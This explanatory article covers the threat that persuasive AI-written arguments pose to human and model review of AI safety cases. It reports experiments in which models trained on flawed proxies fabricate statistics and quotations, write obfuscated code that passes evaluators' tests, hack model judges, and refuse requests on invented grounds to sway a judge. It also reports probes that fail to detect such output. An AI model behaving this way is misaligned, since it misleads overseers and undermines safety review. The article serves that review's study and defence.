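# Persuasive argument construction as a threat to human review of safety arguments

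## What a safety argument is, who reviews it, and what could defeat the review

A safety argument is a chain of reasoning from evidence to the claim that an AI system is acceptably safe in a stated use. A safety case is a structured document that sets out such an argument, with its claims, evidence and assumptions, for someone else to review. Engineers wrote safety cases long before they were applied to AI. The British nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), and the car industry and healthcare later adopted them.

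Two 2024 papers applied the idea to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed safety cases as a tool for both companies that regulate themselves and governments. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) identified four kinds of argument a developer might make (inability, control, trustworthiness and deference). It defined a system as "acceptably safe" if the estimated probability that it causes a catastrophe during a set period of deployment stays below a threshold, for example 0.1%. Developers have since begun to adopt the practice, at least in outline. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues, and describes full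 safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses a common safety engineering definition that requires a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". A document can be compelling without being valid if it convinces readers even though one of its steps fails. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision.

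### Claim, evidence and inference

Google DeepMind's published safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro contains a claim, evidence, and an inference that connects them. The claim is that the model cannot cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The evidence is the model's poor performance on tests of stealth, the ability to act without overseers noticing, and situational awareness, the ability to understand and use facts about its own circumstances. The inference is that causing such harm would require both basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, so a model that lacks either one cannot cause it.

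Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, went through this argument as outside reviewers. They judged that the stealth tests moderately confirm a narrow claim, that the model does not reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed. For the claim that matters, that the model lacks such stealth in real deployment, they found only weak confirmation. They also attacked the premise that severe harm needs stealth at all. In July 2024 one faulty configuration update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, and nobody had hidden anything. An objection of this kind is a defeater: a stated doubt that would, if true, undermine a claim or an inference in a safety case. (Barrett and colleagues held the document to the standard of a deployment decision, though they could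 not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as research.)

The CrowdStrike example damages the safety case's argument but does not appear in it. A reviewer could read every sentence carefully, find the prose clear and the test results accurately reported, and still miss the problem because they did not think of the right counterexample. This is part of why good writing is a poor guide to whether a safety argument is sound.

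### Who assesses the argument

An assessor is anyone, human or model, who must decide whether to accept an argument. A reviewer assesses a safety case, a judge assesses a debate, and a rater assesses a model's outputs during training.

*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes how older industries usually review assurance cases, the broader category that includes safety cases. The organisation that builds the system prepares the case and reviews it first. A certification authority then accepts the case if it finds no major flaw in the reasoning and no major weakness in the evidence. For frontier AI, the equivalent of that authority is still being developed.

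Company staff now do much of the assessing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

External reviewers have started to disagree with developers in public, which is some evidence that the review is real. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined a report in which Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* finds that the report does not adequately support its conclusion. Reviewers work from the argument, which can be flawed even when its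 conclusion is true. In October 2025, METR had disputed some of the reasoning in a different Anthropic report but still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low.

How well outsiders can check a safety argument depends heavily on what they are allowed to see. In November 2026 OpenAI named four organisations whose staff will work as "embedded assessors". According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and their tasks range from looking for models that covertly work against their developers to auditing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program;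 researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects the arrangement to deepen.

Regulators become involved through laws such as California's frontier AI act and the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company assesses the risks of models covered by these laws.

Models can be assessors too. Yu and colleagues had four language models review assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. The models were useful assistants, but they invented some problems and often gave advice too generic to act on, so the researchers concluded that people still have to refine the reviews. That finding may no longer hold, because all four models are well behind those of late 2026. It also leaves open whether a model that reviews better is harder to persuade to accept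 an error.

Much of the confidence in a safety argument depends on these people and models. In the interviews for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), every participant named review as a way of gaining confidence, and one was uncomfortable with how much trust people put in peer review.

### Three abilities

Language models are already used both to judge assurance cases and to write them. Yu and colleagues list several earlier systems that generate them, and a developer could easily go on to ask a model to write the safety argument for the next model. Whether the review still works then depends on three abilities, which people tend to conflate when they call models "capable".

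- Problem-solving ability is how often a model reaches the correct answer to the question at issue. In a safety case the question might be whether a monitoring system would catch a model that sabotages code.
- Persuasive ability is how far the model's text moves an assessor towards accepting a claim, whether or not the claim is true.
- Verification ability belongs to the assessor. It is how well he or she (or it) tells sound arguments from flawed ones.

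Experimenters can measure the author's two abilities separately. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) recorded how often a model's answers were correct and how often people considered them correct, two rates that need not change together.

The question is then whether a highly persuasive author can defeat the assessor's ability to verify an argument when the author's problem-solving ability is ordinary for the argument's subject. Since the models of 2026 exceed human experts in some fields, "not superhuman" has to mean not superhuman in the subject of the particular argument. The author defeats the assessor if the assessor accepts a much larger share of flawed arguments than they would from a less persuasive author who made the same mistakes.

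This differs from the more familiar worry about oversight, in which a system knows so much more than its overseers that they cannot follow its reasons. Here a competent specialist could in principle follow every step. There is a decent argument that the problem should then not arise. Checking an argument is usually easier than finding one, so a reviewer about as skilled as the author should catch the author's mistakes, however well the author writes.

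That argument assumes reviewers can check every step, which may take more time than they have. Yu and colleagues cite an air traffic control safety case of more than 500 pages with nearly 400 supporting documents, and note that reviewers usually know less about the system than its developers do. Barrett and colleagues, a team of six, each spent about a day a week for three months on a single round of comments on one published paper, which adds up to roughly four months of one person's work. Reviewers with less time have to choose where to look, and the author's text influences that choice. We need empirical evidence to know whether a persuasive author can exploit this enough to matter, because the observation that checking is easier than solving doesn't settle the question either way.

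### No intent to deceive is needed

This can happen even if a model has no goal of misleading anyone. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a sample of the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards outputs that the second scores highly. If hurried raters overlook subtle errors and approve of confident or long answers, the second model learns to do the same, and training can reward answers for looking right.

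Reward hacking means getting a high training score by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task. It is called judge hacking when a human or model judge makes those errors. Wen and colleagues call the misleading output that ordinary RLHF can produce "U-Sophistry" (the U stands for "unintended") to distinguish it from deception that researchers deliberately prompt or train a model to produce.

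Human authors have a version of the same problem. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes building a safety case as motivated reasoning, because developers look for the strongest case that the system is safe, and even honest developers are prone to confirmation bias and overconfidence. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a stricter way of building such cases, considers competent outside reviewers a good defence but notes that they usually review the work only occasionally, mostly near the end. A developer who sincerely believes the system is safe may ask a model to write the argument as well as possible, with no dishonest intent, and still give the reviewer a flawed argument in excellent prose.

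### What a higher false acceptance rate does

The false acceptance rate is the share of flawed arguments that an assessor accepts. Wen and colleagues and several other groups call it the false positive rate. It differs from the share of accepted arguments that are flawed, which is what someone relying on the review would want to know.

Suppose reviewers assess 1,000 safety arguments, of which 300 are flawed. They accept 90% of the 700 sound ones, or 630. If they also accept 10% of the flawed ones, or 30, about 4.5% of all accepted arguments are flawed. If a more persuasive author persuades them to accept 40% of the flawed ones, or 120, that share rises to 16%. The table adds two cases in which persuasion also wins over reviewers who had wrongly rejected sound arguments.

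| Sound arguments accepted | Flawed arguments accepted | Total accepted | Share of accepted arguments that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (630) | 10% (30) | 660 | 4.5% |
| 90% (630) | 40% (120) | 750 | 16% |
| 100% (700) | 10% (30) | 730 | 4.1% |
| 100% (700) | 40% (120) | 820 | 14.6% |

*All figures are invented.*

Persuasiveness does no harm in the row with 100% and 10%. It raises the acceptance of sound arguments only, so fewer good systems are held up and a slightly larger share of the accepted arguments is sound. A clear explanation of a correct argument has this same effect, so showing that a model is persuasive is not enough to show that it is dangerous to reviewers. The harm comes from a higher false acceptance rate, and the last row shows that accepting more sound arguments barely makes up for it.

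The arithmetic has a simple general form. Among accepted arguments, the ratio of flawed to sound equals the ratio among those submitted, multiplied by the false acceptance rate and divided by the acceptance rate for sound arguments:

$$\frac{\text{flawed accepted}}{\text{sound accepted}} = \frac{\text{flawed submitted}}{\text{sound submitted}} \times \frac{\text{false acceptance rate}}{\text{acceptance rate for sound arguments}}$$

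So a fourfold rise in the false acceptance rate makes that ratio four times as large, however rare flawed arguments are. If only 5% of submissions were flawed instead of 30%, the share of flawed arguments among those accepted would rise from about 0.6% to about 2.3%. Careful authors reduce the number of flawed arguments that get accepted, but they don't prevent the fourfold increase. Total acceptances also rise, from 660 in the first row to 750 in the second, and a company that tracked only its approval rate could easily mistake this for an improvement in its safety arguments.

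A figure of 40% is plausible for hurried readers. Wen and colleagues gave participants three minutes to check a model's answer against a long passage. Even before the model was trained with RLHF, participants accepted between 41% and 47% of the wrong answers used for the comparison. A safety case reviewer has weeks or months and usually knows the field, so these percentages are not an estimate for safety review. It is safer to use such experiments to test whether the rate changes when the author becomes more persuasive.

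### Debate and consultancy

Many of the relevant experiments come from research on how to supervise models. One of two recurring set-ups is debate, in which two models argue against each other before a judge who decides between them. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) explain in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that each debater has a reason to point out the other's errors, which should help the judge with flaws he or she could not have found alone. This fails if an argument is obfuscated, meaning that it is false but even an opponent as capable as its author cannot feasibly locate the flaw.

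In consultancy, the comparison condition, one model argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and no opponent argues against it before the judge decides. The difference between the judge's accuracy in debate and in consultancy measures what the opponent contributed.

A safety case that only its developer has examined is fairly close to consultancy, and adding an outside reviewer whose job is to find gaps moves it towards debate. The match is loose. The outside reviewer often knows less than the author, whereas the two debaters in an experiment are usually copies of the same model. The judge in an experiment also typically reads a short exchange about a question whose answer the experimenters already know. This last difference affects measurement most. Safety reviews have no answer key, so nobody can calculate a false acceptance rate from past reviews, because the flawed arguments that passed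 look like the others that passed. To measure the rate for safety case reviewers, researchers would have to use seeded flaws, which are errors deliberately added to an argument to test whether reviewers find them. Direct experiments of this kind are still scarce.

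## How training and selection produce convincing errors

Wen and colleagues explain how RLHF can reward answers for looking right by distinguishing three ways of scoring them. The first is true correctness, which is what developers want, but establishing it usually takes several experts and plenty of time. The second is human approval, the verdict of one person who may have only a few minutes. The third is an automatic proxy for human approval, and it is the only score that affects how the model changes in training.

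In one common training method, the model writes several answers to the same question, the proxy scores each one, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. If some answers are right and the proxy scores them higher, the model gets better at the task. If all of them are wrong, their scores still differ, and training reinforces the wrong answers that look best. Unlike debate, this method has no opponent who is rewarded for pointing out the error.

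A little algebra shows why approval can rise while correctness stays flat. Let $c$ be the share of answers that are correct, $a$ the share of correct answers that the assessor accepts, and $f$ the false acceptance rate. Then

$$\text{approval} = c\,a + (1-c)\,f$$

Training can increase approval by raising the share of answers that are correct, the assessor's acceptance rate for correct answers, or the acceptance rate for wrong answers. Suppose half the answers are correct, and the assessor accepts 70% of the correct ones and 45% of the wrong ones, so that approval is 57.5%. Replacing a wrong answer with a correct one raises its chance of approval by 25 points. If training then makes wrong answers convincing enough that the assessor accepts 70% of those too, approval rises to 70%, but half the answers are still wrong and a correct answer is no more likely to be approved than a wrong one. Convincing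 errors therefore also weaken the pressure to be correct. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) derives from the identity relating these quantities that approval can exceed correctness by at most $1-c$, the share of answers that are wrong, so a model that is nearly always right can gain little approval through convincing errors.

A high proxy score does not prove that people would be fooled. Wen and colleagues mention an earlier model trained on a crude automatic score for summaries. It scored well, but its summaries were barely readable. To mislead people, a model has to exploit weaknesses that they share with the proxy, and only a test with real people can show whether it does.

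### The test with human evaluators

Wen and colleagues ran what they describe as the first systematic study of this, on two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, the model read passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and for each question it picked one of two answers and argued for it. APPS consists of programming problems, each with an average of 34 tests that a correct program passes. The researchers compared models before and after RLHF, using Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, each with about 7 billion parameters.

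For the reading questions, the researchers tried two proxies. One imitated people's ratings of arguments about the same kind of question, and the other imitated preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few ratings to train a proxy. Evaluators in a pilot study mostly wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This score correlated with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as well as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

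Thirty-five people hired through the freelance site Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, then assessed the reading answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes per answer. Ten students with Python experience assessed the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. None of the reviewers knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

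| Task and proxy | Change in approval | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the increase of 18 to 24 points.

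Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more mistakes with the trained model, so a few gullible evaluators don't explain the result. Lower effort doesn't explain it either, since in programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's output (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. When the researchers trained models directly on true correctness, correctness went up and the false acceptance rate rose much less, which suggests that the cause was the flawed proxies rather than reinforcement learning itself.

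The evaluators' explanations of their verdicts give some evidence of what misled them. On the reading questions, both versions of the model made up quotations and facts. The untrained version's inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, while the trained version might invent plausible statistics. One evaluator approved a wrong answer because "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The untrained version also sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, the arguments stuck to one answer, and their errors of cause and effect were harder to spot.

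In programming, the trained model's wrong programs often passed all of the evaluator's tests. One passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The earlier model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its code was clear enough for an evaluator to find the mistake. The trained model wrote longer programs with tangled loops and conditions and fewer separate functions, and evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied on testing instead.

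Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading output with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had used one to catch a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared, and it scored 99.3% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. A similar probe did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model. One possible reason is that the first model had an internal state that separated sabotage from normal work, whereas a model that drifts into convincing errors may not represent them as errors. If so, a developer who scans a model for signs of deception and finds none has learned little about whether its safety arguments are sound.

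### Objections to the experiment

Most people would need more than ten minutes to read a 5,000-token passage once. The evaluators had three, so they had to sample it, with the argument as a guide to where to look. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or the evaluators' skill, so their data cannot show how quickly the effect fades with more time or skill.

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll published a more damaging criticism of the training itself, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found in the published code that the proxies for the reading task scored the question, the two answers and the argument without the passage, so they could not tell whether the argument was true. The code also cut the passage given to the model so short that, by their estimate, 86–88% of examples no longer contained the information needed to answer.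 When they reran the original set-up, the trained models gave the same letter (always A, or always B) for about 98% of questions.

Chandna and colleagues then repaired one of the three settings, the reading task with the Chatbot Arena proxy. They used a newer model, Llama 3.1, let it reason before answering, and gave both the model and the proxy the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. They report that Wen's team defended the missing information as part of the design, since human raters often lack the full context too. Chandna and colleagues replied that the paper never mentioned this design choice, and that the raters in the earlier study it drew on had other aids for checking an argument.

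The critics are right about the larger claim, at least for the reading task. Ordinary RLHF gives the model and the proxy enough information to make correct answers worthwhile, so an experiment that withholds that information provides little evidence about how often standard training makes models misleading. The programming result is stronger, but about 30% of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a tight limit on program length might itself have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

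The measurements on people still hold, though. The evaluators had the whole passage, and they accepted far more wrong answers from a small model that usually lacked the information needed to answer correctly. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so their work does not show whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong had become more convincing. They also counted reward hacking only where the proxy score rose and accuracy fell, which excludes cases where the score rose and accuracy stayed flat. They do not dispute the general risk, and say that training on user feedback has already led production systems to mislead people.

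Their repair helps show when the problem arises. The model learned to give true answers when it could find the truth and the proxy could recognise it. When neither was possible, it learned to sound right. Safety arguments could easily fall into the second case, since a rater who scores a model's draft safety case without opening the test logs is in much the same position as a proxy that was not given the passage.

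### Training against model judges

Later experiments replaced the human evaluators with model judges and again found that acceptance rose without a matching rise in accuracy, on problems that the judge could see in full. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two very small models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) on school maths problems. The models were rewarded when a judge, which saw the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer, accepted the solution as right. Across 12 pairings of model and judge, accuracy on new problems never rose by more than about four percentage points on average. The judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. In the most extreme pairing, acceptance rose from 62% to 100% while accuracy fell from 33% to 2%.

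In one of the accepted solutions, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter 8 and Quincy 28. The model works out each number correctly, writes the sum 5 + 8 + 28, and gives the total as 31 instead of 41. The model made this error itself; no researcher seeded it. The judge that missed the error was the best of the four main judges and had several times as many parameters as the model.

Wang's results bear on whether an author must be superhuman to defeat an assessor, because in 11 of the 12 pairings the judge was at least as large as the model and was capable of catching the errors. Better judges accepted fewer wrong answers. The strongest accepted around 50% of them late in training, up from roughly 20%, while the others ended between 76% and 99%. When Wang rewarded true correctness instead of the judge's approval, the larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judge was the reason its accuracy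 had stayed flat. The smaller model did not clearly improve even then, so some of the flat accuracy in the study reflects models that had little left to learn from such a short training run.

Zhou's experiment produced a much larger gap. A 4-billion-parameter model answered school maths problems, judged its own answers, and trained on the ones it accepted. Its acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94% while its true accuracy stayed at about 20%, and the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 91%. The wrong answers also became more convincing to models that had played no part in training. One such judge, with 14 billion parameters, accepted 57% of wrong answers before training and 77% afterwards.

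Accuracy was this low because Zhou told the model to answer without reasoning first, to leave room for errors. With reasoning switched on, accuracy started at 84% and the gap between approval and correctness was only about 9 points, but the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training (in a single run).

The judge could have caught nearly all of these errors. Telling it to recompute the answer and reject when uncertain left the false acceptance rate at 72%. Making it write down its own answer before using the proposed one cut the rate to about 1%. The proposed answer had apparently been influencing the judge's calculation. This remedy requires a judge that can solve the problem and an answer short enough to compare. A safety case usually has no such answer, but a reviewer could still write down the main ways a system might fail before reading the developer's list.

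Most of a safety argument can't be checked against a known correct answer. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied training under this condition in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality, trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, and then trained other models to score well with the smaller judges. When the judges scored immediately, the trained models came to receive top scores from their own judge but falling scores from gpt-oss-120b. When the judges reasoned before scoring, the scores from gpt-oss-120b rose too, which looked like a success.

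When the researchers read the outputs, they found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had learned to refuse requests on invented grounds and add text designed to sway the judge. Rewriting the strong judge's instructions to warn against this pattern did not stop it. On a public benchmark judged by a different model, GPT-4.1, the Llama model beat its reference opponent about 90% of the time in creative writing, ahead of several frontier models of 2025. Two other starting models did not reach the same level.

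A person would reject such output at a glance, so this is judge hacking but not persuasive argument in the normal sense. It matters for safety review where a model screens documents and nobody reads the ones it passes. It is also a warning for developers choosing judges, because after fine-tuning, the two kinds of judge agreed with the strong model about equally well on ordinary text but had very different effects on the models trained against them. Wang's results suggest that a judge's initial accuracy helps but does not guarantee that the judge will withstand a model trained against it.

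### What a model keeps from its judge

A model that learned to please raters on everyday questions might later write a safety argument, so it matters which of its habits carry over. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used many different judges to train models of 7–8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The models memorised individual wrong answers that their judge had rewarded, but only about 9% of this effect carried over to new questions.

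A judge's bias against a whole category of answers spread much further. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The Llama model trained on its verdicts then refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had been able to name, none of which had come up in training. When the researchers set those 12 verdicts by hand and changed nothing else, refusals rose from 5% to 90%. A majority vote of five judges hardly helped, because the judges tended to reject the same answers. Preferences about form also spread. When the researchers rewarded long answers, the models gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs.

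The finding about form is probably the more relevant one for convincing errors. Yue and Vance studied a category where judges rejected right answers, and a habit of accepting some kind of wrong argument might not spread in the same way. The answers in their study were also only a few words long, which left little to embellish. Zhou and Wang tested their models on new problems too, and the wrong answers did become more convincing there, perhaps because those models wrote out their workings and could learn what acceptable workings look like. A model that learned its style from hurried raters would then write a safety case in that style, including any errors it makes there.

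### Choosing the best-looking draft

Selection can produce convincing errors without any training. A developer can ask a model for 16 drafts and keep the one that a judge rates highest. Zhou did this with 120 programming problems, using a small model both to write the programs and to judge them. The selected programs passed the real tests 29% of the time, compared with 27% for programs picked at random. But the judge's acceptance rate exceeded the true pass rate by 59 percentage points for the selected programs, up from 20 for the random ones, because selection mostly found programs that the judge wrongly accepted.

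A judge that usually prefers sound work can still select a flawed draft when it has many to choose from. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring incorrect ones, in which the averages matter less as the number of drafts grows. Suppose sound drafts score 60 on average with a standard deviation of 5, and flawed drafts score 50 with a standard deviation of 10, both normally distributed. Among ten drafts of each kind, the best sound one will score about 68 and the best flawed one about 65. Among a hundred of each, the best sound one will score about 73 and the best flawed one about 75, so the judge will tend to select a flawed draft.

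Selection does not always favour convincing errors. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), a model picked the most promising action at each step of a computer task, and a judge labelled only 17 of 2,300 successful attempts as reward hacking, with no significant increase from selection. An attempt succeeded only if the finished work passed tests, so an action that was merely plausible did not help. The count covers cheating, such as editing the tests, and would not include honest mistakes that the tests missed. Safety arguments about future deployment rarely have a test of this kind.

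### Resubmitting until a draft passes

An author can also submit drafts one after another until the assessor accepts one. If each flawed draft passes with probability $f$, independently of the others, then the probability that at least one of $k$ submissions passes is

$$1-(1-f)^k$$

because all $k$ fail with probability $(1-f)^k$. With $f = 0.05$ and $k = 20$ this is 64%. An assessor who catches 95% of flawed arguments will more likely than not accept one from an author who tries 20 times.

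The formula assumes that every draft is flawed, which is true if the system is unsafe and the argument's conclusion is therefore false. It also assumes that the author can keep trying freely, and that the assessor treats each draft as new and does not grow more suspicious. The least realistic assumption is that the drafts' chances of success are independent, because drafts of the same argument tend to share their main flaw, and an assessor who notices it once will probably notice it again.

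One way to model this is to let the pass probability differ between cases. The second and third rows of the table have the same average pass probability of 5%, but in the third row half of the cases contain a flaw that the assessor always catches.

| Chance that a flawed draft passes | 1 submission | 5 submissions | 10 submissions | 20 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% in every case | 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
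| 5% in every case | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 0% in half the cases, 10% in the rest | 5% | 20% | 33% | 44% |
| 0% in 95% of cases, 100% in the rest | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Correlation of this kind always lowers the chance that at least one submission passes, and with perfect correlation (the last row) resubmitting doesn't raise that chance at all. Learning from rejections raises it. If a submission's chance of passing starts at 5% and rises by one point with each revision, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 63%, compared with 40% if each has a 5% chance. Varying the drafts also helps the author, since a new approach may avoid the objection that got the last one rejected.

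A developer could easily run 20 drafts of a safety case past an in-house model reviewer and send only the one that passed to an outside reviewer. This puts the outside reviewer at a disadvantage to the extent that both reviewers miss the same errors. When Zhou gave wrong programs to three judges from two model families, all three accepted the same 16% of them, 2.4 times the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated.

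*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) points out that an answer which passes only after many failures is more likely to be flawed. The failures suggest that few of the author's drafts are sound. For example, an assessor might accept 90% of sound drafts and 5% of flawed ones. If 70% of an author's drafts are sound, about 2% of those that pass are flawed. If only 5% are sound, few drafts pass, and about half of those that do are flawed. When human experts rechecked answers to maths problems that an automatic check had accepted, they found more flawed answers among problems that had needed more attempts.

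*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found the same pattern when models wrote programs and imperfect tests checked them. The models solved easy problems within a few attempts, so later passes came increasingly from hard problems, where a pass was more likely to be false. Once the researchers penalized false passes, further attempts soon did more harm than good, and with a large enough penalty the best number of attempts was zero. A safety reviewer who receives a single polished document cannot allow for the effect of repeated attempts unless the developer discloses how many earlier drafts there were and what happened to them.

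## How persuasive current models are, and where the advantage comes from

The small models that misled Wen's evaluators had no instructions to persuade anyone. When researchers do tell frontier models to persuade, the models now beat skilled people, at least in text conversations about politics. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence, from four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The study comes from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

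Three of the experiments measured attitudes. Each participant rated their agreement with one of ten statements about British policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a partner who argued for the statement, and then rated it again. The partner was either a person or a frontier model such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and the researchers did not tell participants which. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. An active control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic instead. Comparing the other groups with this one removes any shift caused merely by chatting with a model and answering the same questions twice.

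| Human persuaders | Who they were | Shift in attitudes against the control (points) | Models' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 fundraisers with a median of about 10,000 past conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 top performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition | 8.3 | 4.6 |
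| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the same debaters | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had plenty of help. They chose the ten issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before the second experiment, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could chat with the model that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the model would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. (The lead of 4.6 points pools three experiments. In the first experiment alone it was 6.0, and that is the figure to compare with the 4.1 after coaching.)

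Even the highest of the researchers' 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was 4 points below the models' average.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. Participants who talked to them gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more than the control group. Models can therefore influence people's actions as well as their questionnaire answers, though the stakes were tiny.

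The effects had mostly faded when the researchers asked participants about the policies again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to a level the researchers could not distinguish from zero. This is limited reassurance for safety review, where people usually decide soon after reading.

### Making a model write at human speed

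The models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while elite debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The second experiment added a condition that limited the models to roughly the debaters' message length and delayed each reply by about a minute and a half. The models' lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6). The restricted models kept people talking for as many turns as the unrestricted ones, so shorter conversations do not explain the drop.

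At equal length and speed, the models were about as persuasive as coached champions. Their superhuman results came from writing more and faster than humans could, and there is no sign here that their arguments were better. The restriction changed length and speed together, so it cannot show which mattered more. The chat software also slowed the humans down by disabling pasting and preventing them from typing while they waited for a reply.

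A human author of a safety case has weeks to write it and isn't limited by typing speed, so a model's document of the same length might be no more persuasive than a good engineer's. But a model can easily write a document several times as long, and it can answer a reviewer's question with three pages of detail within minutes.

### The number of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra text works because it carries more information. Unrestricted models made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and restricted ones made about 12. Restricting the models also lowered participants' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned by nearly 12 points each. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood each fell about half as much.

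Across 13 groups of human and model persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect and predicted it better than the number of words did. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear remaining difference between models and humans. These results are correlational, since the researchers never varied the number of claims while holding everything else fixed.

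An earlier, larger study had similar results. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 models. For each conversation, they randomly chose one of eight instructions for the model. Telling it to provide facts and evidence shifted attitudes by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to appeal to the person's moral values, or to draw out their views before arguing, shifted attitudes less than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

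In the 2025 study, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions, and 75% among models that had received their developers' own training.

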